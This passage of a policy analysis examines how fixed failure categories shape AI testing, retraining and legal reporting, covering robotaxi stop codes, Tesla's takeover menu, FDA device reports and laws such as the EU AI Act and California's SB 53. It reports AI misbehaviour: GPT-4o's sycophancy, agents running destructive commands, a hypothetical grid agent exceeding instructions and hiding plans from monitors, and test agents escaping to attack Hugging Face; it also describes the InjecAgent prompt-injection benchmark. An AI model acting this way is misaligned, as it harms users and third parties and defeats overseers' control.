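A recent experiment with coding agents shows how much data the approach can require. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, a language model described the failures in about 5,000 sessions, and software grouped the descriptions into 538 kinds. At the start of testing, about 15% of sessions would have produced a kind of failure not yet seen. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to certify, with 95% confidence, that this share had fallen below 10%.

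The experiment used a stricter method than the basic Good–Turing formula. A developer who recalculates the Good–Turing estimate after every test and stops testing as soon as it looks low will sometimes stop because of a lucky streak. The stricter method gives an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks it.

### When the estimate fails

Both methods assume that future events will come from the same mix as past ones. A log of 400 stops from a dry summer gives little information about the first week of snow. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) similarly criticizes safety statistics for self-driving cars, because many of these statistics assume a constant failure rate even though companies update the software and the cars' surroundings change.

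Analysts can correct for a change in the mix of conditions if they know its size. If roadworks make up 10% of test drives but 20% of real trips, they can give a new failure at roadworks double weight. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* calls the problem "hopeless" if the mix can shift arbitrarily from one event to the next, because past events then contain no information about future ones.

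Repairs also change the mix of stops. If a single software bug caused 250 of the 400 stops and an update removes it, 150 relevant stops remain. With ten kinds seen only once, the estimated chance that the next stop is of a new kind rises from 10/400, or 2.5%, to 10/150, or 6.7%. New kinds are no more frequent per mile than before, but they make up a larger share of the remaining stops, so the old estimate would be too low.

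The estimate also doesn't measure severity. The unseen 2.5% could consist of cars pausing for plastic bags, or it could include a car dragging a pedestrian. Pal and colleagues define a version that weights each state by its risk, but analysts would have to assign weights to situations nobody has encountered.

### The long tail of driving situations

Self-driving cars are a hard case because each unusual situation is rare but there are very many of them, a pattern engineers call a long or heavy tail. Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) illustrates this with two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developer drives a billion test miles. The rows for kinds of surprise seen once and for the Good–Turing estimate are calculated from Koopman's figures.

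| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of the same kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during testing | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of kinds seen | Practically all | About 1% |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Almost none | About 990 |
| Good–Turing estimate | Almost 0% | About 99% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing every kind seen | Far more than 1 million | 1.01 million |

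Both worlds have the same number of surprises, and a short list of codes such as "weather" and "other road users" could produce the same totals in both. Yet a billion miles of testing nearly solves the problem in one world and barely helps in the other. To tell the two worlds apart, someone has to read the descriptions and notice the kinds of surprise that occur only once.

Nobody knows exactly how often rare situations occur overall. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman argues that there are too many to catch, partly because many are new combinations of ordinary things. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign and a construction worker holding up a portable one both involve a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign. In the first situation, a car should stop and then go, but in the second it should wait until the worker turns the sign. A list with an entry for each object would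 not include the combinations that distinguish these situations.

The car industry's standard for failures of this type, ISO 21448 (*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, 2022), covers hazards that arise because a system's specification or performance is inadequate, even though no part has broken. As *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains, the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. It aims to shrink the set that is both unknown and hazardous.

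According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), developers can assess known scenarios one by one but need statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) proposes a way to calculate how many recorded scenarios a developer needs to be confident that the collection includes every category above a given frequency. For a single category that makes up 1 in 1,000 scenarios, about 3,000 random recordings give a 95% chance of including it at least once. For a category that makes up 1 in a million, the same chance requires about 3 million recordings.

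*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that, with a heavy tail, it might be economically infeasible to find enough unknown hazardous scenarios before release. ISO 21448 therefore also requires monitoring after release, which can include checking whether the earlier estimate of the remaining risk was accurate. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarizes these steps. Stops on public roads are useful for such checks, but a company that records only one of California's nine causes for each stop would learn little from them about unknown scenarios.

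### Failures that nobody was looking for

Lists also determine what people test for. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark that tests whether an attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the data it retrieves. The benchmark combines 17 tools with 62 attacks, making 1,054 cases. Kumar and colleagues matched each tool to the most similar kind of deployed system and found that the cases covered only enterprise assistants, web browsers and coding agents, which are 3 of the 12 attack surfaces in their registry. The benchmark left out, for example, agents' memory stores and groups of agents that work together.

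The benchmark also covers none of the registry's 92 failures without an attacker, such as agents that ran destructive commands or published something without being told to. Testing for these would require, for example, varying an agent's workload and permissions without adding any malicious text. This gap follows from InjecAgent's purpose, which is to study one type of attack. But a developer might mistake a good score for evidence that an agent is safe in general, even though the benchmark's thousand cases all test variations of the same failure.

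A better-known example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The company began returning to the previous version on April 28.

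OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the release process did not prevent this. Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model's abilities and behavior, ran safety evaluations, had experts try the model, and ran a trial with a small number of users. None of its release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. The behavior tests generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some of the experts said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI decided to launch because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

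User feedback may have contributed to the problem as well as hiding it. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The trial then used similar ratings to judge the result. Stop codes would not have revealed the problem either, because flattering replies end normally, just as good ones do.

OpenAI already knew about sycophancy, however. Its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, its published guidelines for model behavior discouraged it, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The release tests did not yet reflect this knowledge. This is more encouraging than an unforeseeable failure, since a company can compare its tests with its own guidelines before each launch.

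OpenAI added sycophancy to its release tests, which should help with that problem but not with the next unlisted one. It also made two broader changes that may matter more, committing to block launches over qualitative concerns even when the metrics look good and planning to let volunteers try some models before release.

Some failures of medical AI don't appear in any single case. Babic and colleagues describe a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. No individual prediction is clearly wrong, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. The device is badly miscalibrated, but someone has to compare its predictions with outcomes across the whole group to notice. The FDA's system collects reports of individual events, so it has no way to record this, or a decline in a model's accuracy because the patients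 have changed. Doctors who find a tool useless may also ignore it without telling anyone.

Monitoring software also depends on its list of failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Some of those incidents may have been familiar problems that the monitors missed. Still, a company that relied only on its monitors would have had a very incomplete log.

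### What fixed lists do well

Most failures are of a kind already seen. Based on the log of 400 stops, there is about a 97.5% chance that the next stop will be too. An operator can record such a stop by choosing a code in seconds, and a machine can do it faster. Anyone can then count the codes by month or product without reading the reports.

A shared list also lets people combine small numbers of reports. A fault that affects a handful of patients in each of ten countries may look like bad luck to each national regulator, but pooling the reports under one code can reveal a pattern. Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF publishes regulatory reliance playbook, document on selecting adverse event terminologies*, reports the IMDRF's view that consistent terms can help regulators detect safety signals sooner. Babic and colleagues relied on fixed product codes for one of their own main findings, that fewer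 than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports on AI devices.

Even a badly fitting code can draw attention to a new, frequent failure. If an update makes robotaxis brake for shadows, the company may record the stops as "road surface", but a sudden rise in that code would still lead somebody to investigate. Fixed lists are much worse at revealing rare failures, which barely change the totals. The practical question is how to find these failures while keeping the counts.

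### What the remedies cost

The most useful addition to a fixed list is a written description of each case next to its code. Analysts can use the descriptions to estimate how likely new kinds of failure are, correct wrong codes and reclassify old cases when the list changes. Writing and reading the descriptions takes time. In 2025 Babic and colleagues considered a large-scale analysis of the FDA's narratives infeasible, but language models have since made this much less work.

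People still have to check the models' work. In the experiment with coding agents, a language model labeled the sessions and the testers verified only some of the labels. This reduced the number of verified labels from 3,045 to 896, but the same level of assurance required 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045. The approach saves money if running the extra sessions costs less than having experts verify the extra labels. No method can identify the kind of failure from a description that contains no information, such as the stock phrases that companies pasted into California's disengagement reports.

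Another option is to revise the list regularly and publish a crosswalk, a table that matches old codes to new ones or one list's codes to another's. The IMDRF does this for medical devices. Its 2025 revision added 36 terms, changed 56 and retired eight, according to Boldrick and Pugh (2025). For the next revision it accepted 128 of 380 change requests, and it also published a mapping from its broader device codes to MedDRA, a separate medical terminology (IMDRF, 2026). Someone has to judge the requests, and the list's users then have to update their forms and retrain their coders.

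A crosswalk also handles merged categories better than split ones. If a new list merges "camera fault" and "lidar fault" into "sensor fault", analysts can convert the old records automatically. If it splits "software" into "crash" and "wrong prediction", they can't tell where an old record belongs unless somebody described what happened. Without descriptions, they can follow the trend across the change only by using the broader category. This is why Sidhu and colleagues warn that continual revision breaks comparability.

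Reviewing the list only when the share of stops coded "other" grows takes less work. A company could read every "other" report once they exceed 5% of the month's stops. This would catch a new failure that happens repeatedly, but a single serious event would not trigger a review, so the company would also need to read reports of severe cases regardless of the total. Setting a target to keep "other" small would be counterproductive, because coders could meet it by forcing unusual cases into codes that don't fit.

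Allowing several labels per event helps analysts notice new combinations of familiar things. An event labeled "pedestrian", "stop sign" and "construction" could stand out even if each label is common. Multiple labels make totals harder to interpret, but choosing a main label for each event can reduce this problem. Kumar and colleagues assigned 964 codes from a standard list of agent risks to 451 records, an average of 2.14 each, and put the dominant code first. Analysts can therefore count each record once by its first code and still search the others.

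None of these remedies helps with failures that nobody logs. To find those, people have to examine some runs that apparently went well. The method for testing coding agents depends on this when the labels come from imperfect software, because every real failure must have some chance of being checked, including those the software labeled as successes. If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen runs and find no unlisted failure, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 runs contain one that they would recognize. That is a lot of reading for modest assurance, and it works only if reviewers can report behavior that seems wrong but doesn't have a name yet.

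## How stop codes steer repair and retraining

Developers can use stop codes to decide which stops to examine first, who should examine them and which examples to train on next. They have published little about how they do this, so some of the steps below are reconstructions.

### From a code to a remedy

Suppose the company whose car halted at the roadworks codes the stop as "construction". Someone first has to decide how urgent the case is. If the stop delayed a fire engine, it would probably be handled before a hundred stops that only annoyed passengers. The code then helps determine which team gets the case, and a wrong code can send it to people who have no reason to look for the real fault.

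The team next has to find out whether the stop was a one-off. Searching for the same code would return every stop at a construction site, including those where nobody was directing traffic. It would miss any stop in front of a worker giving hand signals if that stop was coded "software issue". Searching the recordings for people directing traffic by hand would find these stops under either code, but the company would need software or staff to label the recordings.

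Even a correct code leaves several remedies open, depending on what the engineers find.

| Finding at the roadworks | Possible remedy | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| The software misread the worker's signals | New training data | Signals from workers who were not in the training data |
| The car asked for remote help that it didn't need | A changed rule | Sites where it does need help |
| The map showed the closed lane as open | A map change | Other routes that use the same stretch of road |
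| The software can't yet handle traffic directed by hand | A narrower operating area | Whether cars really avoid such sites |
| Dust from the site blocked a sensor | Better sensor cleaning, or a different sensor | Performance in dust, rain and snow |

Recalls sometimes make remedies public. In notes on a 2023 recall of its driver assistance software, then called Full Self-Driving Beta, Tesla said the software would now treat continuing straight from a turn lane as a lane change and use the turn signal. Tesla also removed a setting that let drivers exceed the detected speed limit by a fixed amount. Neither change necessarily involved retraining.

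Testing also has to check whether cars fail to stop when they should. The database of stops at roadworks includes many unnecessary stops but no cases where a car wrongly kept going, so a model retrained only on those stops could learn to keep going even when it should stop. California barred Waymo from its freeways because of cars that had kept going when they should have stopped. The engineers also need to keep some of the similar cases out of the training data so they can fairly check whether the fix works on cases the model hasn't seen.

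### Waymo's feedback loop

Waymo has published more about repair and retraining than most developers, but its process starts with driving that software has flagged, not with stop codes. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a program called the Critic, which searches the records of driverless trips for poor driving. Waymo then generates better versions of what the car did and uses them as training data. It tests the retrained software in a simulator, where the Critic checks whether the problem is gone. Waymo releases the update only after confirming through its safety process that there is no unreasonable risk.

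Waymo's later *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds feedback from riders and communities as a second source of cases. It also mentions software that sorts the selected data into categories before retraining. The Critic checks millions of road miles a week for problems ranging from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking. People could not review that many miles, and Waymo's engineers concentrate on the most complex cases.

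In Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025), a steering committee and a safety board also have roles in the final decision on whether the cars are ready for a new area. They must keep the remaining risk in line with targets the company set beforehand.

Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the driving software would risk "grading its own homework". But the Critic isn't fully independent, because Waymo built it, the driving software and the simulator on the same underlying model. If that model tends to mistake a certain kind of trailer for open road, the Critic may rate driving toward one as acceptable. Rider complaints and collision records are useful partly because they don't depend on the model.

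Waymo's two accounts of the loop leave out much of what an outsider would need to judge it. They don't list the categories, explain how a case reaches a particular team, or give the share of flagged cases that lead to retraining instead of a new rule or map. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) presented the first account as an attempt to build trust after a few deadly incidents involving pets. That account can fairly be read as a description of how the loop is meant to work, since it contains no failed fixes.

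### Tesla's takeover menu

Tesla collects its customers' reasons for taking over from its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, or FSD. The software steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Since 2023, drivers have been able to send voice feedback after taking over. Tesla also used an on-screen prompt to ask for a reason, but it disappeared after a few seconds if the driver ignored it.

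In late April 2026 Tesla made the prompt stay on the screen until the driver answered, according to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on 'Full Self-Driving'*. The first choices were "Preference", "Comfort", "Critical" and "Other", and drivers could record a voice note instead. The prompt had no dismiss button or time limit, and it stayed on the screen even after the car was in park.

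Tesla changed the menu twice within days. After drivers pointed out that they had no good way to report a bad route, Tesla replaced "Other" with "Navigation", as Internet Info Agency (2026) reported on April 29. An update at the start of May, described in Tesla North's *Tesla Refines FSD Intervention Screen with Slicker, Less Obtrusive Design*, made the prompt smaller and moved it lower on the screen, so it no longer blocked other controls, such as navigation and climate. The choices were now "Navigation", "Preference", "Discomfort" (previously "Comfort") and "Critical". Drivers still couldn't swipe the prompt away.

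The complaints concerned both safety and the quality of the answers. The prompt appears just after a takeover, when the driver may need to concentrate on the road. Electrek reported that several drivers tapped a random option because none fit, and Ro (2026), in *Tesla implements an undismissible feedback window when intervening FSD*, made the same criticism. A Cybertruck owner who posts on a forum as cybergriz said they had forgotten why they took over by the time they noticed the prompt, and suggested a 30-second time limit.

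These are anecdotes, and nobody outside Tesla knows what share of the answers are arbitrary. But the design makes such answers likely. A driver who takes over to back into a charging space may have no complaint, and according to TeslaMagz, many owners choose "Preference" then. With "Other" gone, "Preference" has in effect become the catch-all. Tesla could have added "Navigation" and kept "Other", or added an entry such as "nothing was wrong".

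Drivers also found that they can clear the prompt by pressing the microphone button twice, which sends an empty voice note. This is better for Tesla than a random tap, because engineers can recognize an empty note as a missing answer and leave it out, while a random "Critical" looks the same as a real one.

Tesla has said little about how it uses the reasons drivers select. The release notes reprinted in TeslaMagz's *Tesla FSD v14.3.2 is now rolling out* (2026) contain one line about this: "Help Tesla improve Self-Driving by selecting an intervention reason". They also mention training on difficult examples from customers' cars, but don't connect those examples to the menu of reasons. Electrek inferred that the categories give Tesla a cleaner training signal. That is plausible, but Tesla might also use them to rank problems, choose recordings for people to review, or compare software versions.

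Later releases kept the request, including the one described in Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6*. Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6* also records a new display of the distance driven without an intervention, and the addition of the driver's longest streak to the car's app. The streak could also affect the data, because some drivers may wait a little longer before taking over in order to keep it. The nuclear industry similarly feared that counting manual shutdowns would make operators hesitate. There is no published evidence that drivers have delayed taking over for this reason.

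### What miscoding does to the critical cases

Suppose Tesla, or any company with a similar menu, collects 1,000 takeovers, of which 100 are truly critical. Drivers code 20% of the critical takeovers as something else and 5% of the other 900 as critical.

| | Coded critical | Coded as something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly critical | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not critical | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

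The "critical" set holds 125 cases, but only 80 of them (64%) belong there. If the company trains on the whole set, more than a third of its examples of dangerous driving will be mislabeled, and the model might learn to slow down for harmless things.

Engineers can remove the 45 wrong cases by watching 125 recordings. Finding the 20 missing ones takes much more work because they are spread among the other 875 recordings, about one in every 44. Engineers could estimate how many are missing from a random sample, but it would miss most of them.

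The set also becomes less accurate as the car improves. Suppose updates reduce the truly critical takeovers to 20 in 1,000, and drivers make mistakes at the same rates. They will correctly code 16 of the 20 as critical and wrongly add 49 of the other 980. Only 25% of the 65 cases in the new set belong there. Cases coded critical have fallen by about half, while truly critical ones have fallen by 80%, so the company would underestimate its progress.

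These figures assume that drivers miscode all critical takeovers at the same rate. But someone who has just swerved around a truck may be the least able to deal with a menu and the most likely to clear it without thinking. The 20 missing cases could then include many of the worst ones. Tesla could reduce this problem by checking drivers' answers against the car's measurements. A takeover coded "Preference" is worth reviewing if it began with hard braking and a sharp turn of the wheel.

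Errors in stop codes matter less when engineers use the codes only to decide what to look at first. A wrong code then wastes some time or delays a repair. If the codes go straight into training as labels, an error may go unnoticed until the car behaves differently.

### What the codes cannot supply

A takeover code exists only if somebody took over. If a car passes a cyclist with 20 centimeters to spare while its driver is looking at the mirror, the trip continues and no prompt for a code appears. That near miss may be more useful for training than many recorded takeovers. A driverless car has nobody to notice near misses, so its stop codes can cover only the problems that made it stop.

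Waymo's approach is better suited to such cases because the Critic examines trips whether or not they were interrupted. But it can flag only what it recognizes as poor driving. Asking passengers and cyclists reveals some of what the Critic misses, though they won't report dangers they didn't see.

Codes also don't record the correct behavior. An engineer who sees "critical" learns that something was wrong, but training a model on examples requires showing what the car should have done. The driver's actions after a takeover can serve as an example, but not always a good one. A startled driver may brake much harder than necessary, and a driver who took over to park wasn't correcting a mistake.

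At the roadworks, the right action might have been to follow the worker's signal, wait a few seconds, or take another street before reaching the site. For cases like this, Waymo generates alternative behavior and tests it in simulation. It also uses reinforcement learning, where the software tries actions in the simulator and receives rewards or penalties. This avoids the need for a perfect example, but someone still has to decide what to reward, and a reward for completing trips without stopping would favor a car that ignores the worker.

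"Preference" is the hardest code to use for repair and retraining. One driver may take over because the car is too slow to change lanes, and another because it changes lanes too readily. Retraining on both sets of corrections could leave the model somewhere in the middle and satisfy neither driver. A setting that lets drivers choose how readily the car changes lanes may work better than more data.

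For language models, too, a code for a safety refusal doesn't include the answer the model should have given, and a thumbs-down, like those OpenAI trained on before the GPT-4o rollback, doesn't show what the user disliked.

### What companies report doing

Outsiders can try to learn about repairs from public records of AI incidents. Popchanovska and colleagues published a taxonomy of responses to such incidents in March 2026 and revised it in December. Their sample has 9,705 entries, each consisting of one news article. Of these, 1,200 come from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD's monitor. They found a reported response in 6,902 entries and sorted 6,893 of them into 32 kinds of response in eight categories.

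The taxonomy has no separate entry for retraining a model or rolling one back. The nearest category covers restrictions, such as removing a feature, pausing a product or withdrawing a service, and would probably include rollbacks.

| Response | Share of classified entries, depending on the database |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
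| Restriction or withdrawal | 19.5–25.2% |
| Training and support for people | 10.8–16.5% |
| Avoidance or denial | 3.3–4.4% |
| Retraining of the model | No separate figure |

These shares overlap because an entry can have up to five labels. They also exclude entries with no reported response, so restrictions follow a smaller share of all incidents than the table shows. The training row includes programs to retrain workers and help for users, but not the retraining of AI models.

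The missing figure for retraining probably wouldn't mean much anyway. Popchanovska and colleagues point out that companies rarely disclose model updates and other engineering work, whereas lawsuits and official orders tend to reach the news. A company might retrain its model after half of its incidents without any article mentioning it. The classification can also count retraining that never happened, because it includes announced plans along with completed actions.

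Some entries show how rough the figures for restrictions are. The publisher of CNET, a technology news site, paused its AI-written articles after they were found to contain errors, but the entry has no restriction label. Another entry, about a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely said had murdered his children, has the label, but the restriction in the article was Apple's suspension of a different product. The same entry contains a rare public example of a technical change, in which ChatGPT began searching current news articles when looking for information about people. Search may correct some false statements without changing what the model learned in training.

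The taxonomy is therefore useful for studying what organizations do in public, but it can't show how often an incident code leads to retraining. Measuring that would require companies to record the code, the remedy and the later results together and publish them.

### Retraining that regulators approve in advance

Medical devices are unusual because regulators can see some of the planned repairs before anything goes wrong. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness generally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). That would slow the maintenance of a model that needs regular retraining.

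Congress created an alternative in December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which sets out future changes to the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time, as long as it follows the plan. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance on devices that use AI, the manufacturer should describe the changes, assess their benefits and risks, and explain how it will collect data and retrain, test and release each update.

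Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and the software raises too many false alarms on images from one brand of scanner. The plan might allow retraining on more images from that scanner. It could require the new version to find at least 95% of collapsed lungs in a separate set of test images and to raise fewer false alarms than the old one. The company could use hospitals' reports, coded as false alarms and sorted by scanner, to decide when to start retraining.

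If the reports instead showed that doctors wanted to use the software on children, and the FDA had authorized it only for adults, the scanner's plan would not help. The company would need to make a new submission. A plan is a fixed list of remedies that works well for problems the company foresaw. By design, any other problem goes to the regulator.

The plan should guard against repeated attempts at the test. If a version that isn't good enough has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the company tries ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%, assuming the results are independent. Using fresh test images or limiting the number of attempts would reduce this risk.

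A plan also doesn't correct errors in the reports that lead a company to retrain. Some malfunctions reported to the FDA are users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips in a blood glucose monitor. A company that treated the resulting readings as software errors could follow an approved procedure exactly and still train the monitor to compensate for expired strips, which would make it less accurate for patients who use good ones.

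## How categories decide reporting duties, sanctions and blame

Categories have legal effects well beyond medical devices. A company may have only days to report an event that fits a category in a statute, but often need not disclose one that fits no category. Categories can also determine whether a regulator may restrict a fleet without notice, and they influence whom people blame after an accident.

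### Three laws and one near miss

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report every "serious incident". The term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a provider has two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for anything else. Under draft guidance that the European Commission published in September 2025, indirect harm also counts, such as when software misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment.

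Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, in some cases until August 2028.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. Its "critical safety incident" has four entries, which a California Assembly bill analysis sets out:

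- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), or tampering with them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

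A developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours, according to the statute's text at Counsel Stack. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses California's definition of an incident but gives developers 72 hours to report it.

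Suppose an agent built on a frontier model helps run a regional power grid in Europe or the United States. It goes beyond its instructions and prepares to disconnect a dozen substations, but an engineer blocks the commands a minute before they take effect. The table shows how the three laws apply to this near miss and to worse versions of it.

| Version | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
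| The engineer blocks the commands | No report | No report | No report |
| The same, but the model had hidden its plan from its developer's monitors | No report | 15 days, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 72 hours, on the same condition |
| The power fails for a day and nobody is hurt | Unclear | No report, unless the damage is catastrophic | Same as California |
| Somebody dies in the blackout | 10 days | 15 days, if the cause counts as a loss of control | 72 hours, on the same condition |

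It is unclear whether EU law requires the provider to report the one-day blackout as a disruption, because the disruption has to be irreversible and the power came back. The provider might still have to report any serious harm to property.

California's 24-hour deadline applies only to an event that already fits one of the four entries. If the agent in the first version were still running and likely to try again, people might be in imminent danger, but the developer would have no duty to report under this law.

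New York nearly had a broader rule. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 also covered cases where a model acted without a user's request, if the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The near miss on the grid might have qualified. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically, but that no widely adopted system does this for AI.

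### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested these definitions. AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

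The AI Incident Database has an entry for the attack, which fits its broad definition of a harm event. LawAI considered the laws of California, New York and Illinois and found it "far from clear" whether OpenAI had a duty to report the attack. Two of California's four categories of reportable incident don't apply without a death or an injury. A third covers catastrophic harm, and the damage would have to be enormous to qualify. The fourth covers deception, but it requires the model to have deceived its own developer, not just a third party.

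Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, said more definitely that the law did not apply, and reported that Scott Wiener, the law's author, considered this a mistake. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law.

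Other laws can still apply to an event outside the reporting category. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026. The complaint relies on older statutes against unfair competition and public nuisance. But a lawsuit is a slow way to gather information. According to the Attorney General, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted descriptions of selected incidents. These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

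LawAI argues that mandatory reports narrow the gap between what companies and governments know about AI. A duty to report every loss of control in testing could produce many reports about trivial events. A short quarterly summary would be a reasonable compromise. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state a similar summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally.

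SB 53 also gives legal force to categories that companies write themselves. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and CalMatters (2025) reported fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disputed this and called the relevant wording of its framework ambiguous, according to Fortune (2026). The risk of being fined for breaking their own rules gives companies a reason to write them vaguely.

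### Which crashes companies must report

For road vehicles, the main US federal reporting duty comes from a standing order issued by NHTSA, the car safety regulator. The order, as amended in June 2025, distinguishes automated driving systems, which do all of the driving at least some of the time (SAE Levels 3 to 5), from Level 2 driver assistance, which needs constant supervision.

| Event | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
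|---|---|---|
| Crash with a death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| Minor crash with more than $1,000 of property damage | Monthly | No report |
| Near miss | No report | No report |

The order covers a crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Without this rule, if a system disengaged two seconds before impact, the company could classify the crash as an ordinary human one because a human driver was in control when it happened. A car at 65 miles per hour travels almost 900 meters in 30 seconds, so the rule covers nearly every handover that could have contributed to a crash.

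The reporting rule also covers some crashes that had nothing to do with the system, such as when a driver switches the system off, drives normally for 25 seconds and then hits a deer hard enough to set off the airbags. Erring toward too many reports is sensible because investigators can later set aside an irrelevant crash, but they can't examine one that nobody reported.

California requires holders of its self-driving permits to send the state the full federal crash report. Under the California DMV's rules for deployed cars, the June 2025 requirements of NHTSA's crash-reporting order will still apply in the state if NHTSA rescinds the order. A rescission therefore wouldn't end California's series of crash reports, though the state itself chose to end its series of disengagement reports.

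### Automation level as a boundary

The line between Level 2 and Level 3 matters even more in California, where most of the state's reporting rules apply only from Level 3 up. Tesla described its Full Self-Driving software as driver assistance that needs "a fully attentive driver". That classification kept customers' cars outside the state's rules for autonomous vehicles, so Tesla did not have to include customers' takeovers from the software in its disengagement reports.

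The DMV began to reconsider in January 2022. Shekhawat and Kalia (2022), in *California DMV Reviewing Approach to Regulating Tesla’s Public Self-Driving Test*, reported that the department cited software updates, videos of dangerous use, federal investigations and the views of outside experts. A different classification would have required Tesla to disclose crashes and disengagements in reports that the public could read.

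Suppose the same software fault makes two cars in California drift toward a parked van, and a person takes over in each. The company running a Level 4 test car must report a system failure to the state, with a cause from the state's list, but the state receives no report if the car is a customer's supervised car. Tesla may still learn the driver's reason from its on-screen menu, but that information goes only to the company.

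One argument for the boundary is that a supervised car has a driver who is supposed to catch its mistakes. Another is that drivers take over for so many harmless reasons that reporting every takeover would reveal little about safety. But the danger depends on how people use the software. If drivers trust it enough to stop watching the road, the legal classification no longer describes how they drive. The boundary also rewards a company for keeping a person nominally in charge when its software does most of the driving.

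The 2026 rules make the company's own description less decisive. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines an autonomous vehicle as one capable of operating at Levels 3 to 5 or "designed with the goal" of doing so. To decide whether a vehicle qualifies, the department may use any relevant information, including the manufacturer's demonstrations, reports by other regulators and media sources. A video of a car driving with nobody watching the road could now count as evidence that the car is autonomous, even if its manual tells drivers to pay attention.

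The phrase "designed with the goal" could apply broadly, since a company may sell a supervised system today and tell investors that the same cars will soon drive themselves. But a stated ambition for future software doesn't establish what the current version was designed to do. The rule allows but doesn't require the DMV to reclassify such a system.

### California's ladder of sanctions

Reports and complaints can lead the California DMV to act against a permit. The mildest step is a restriction, such as a smaller fleet or a ban on certain roads. The DMV can also suspend or revoke the permit. The procedure depends on the type of permit and on how urgent the danger is.

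| | Testing permit | Deployment permit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal notice before suspension or revocation | 15 days | 30 days |
| Grounds for immediate action | Imminent hazard | Imminent hazard, or any of eight others |
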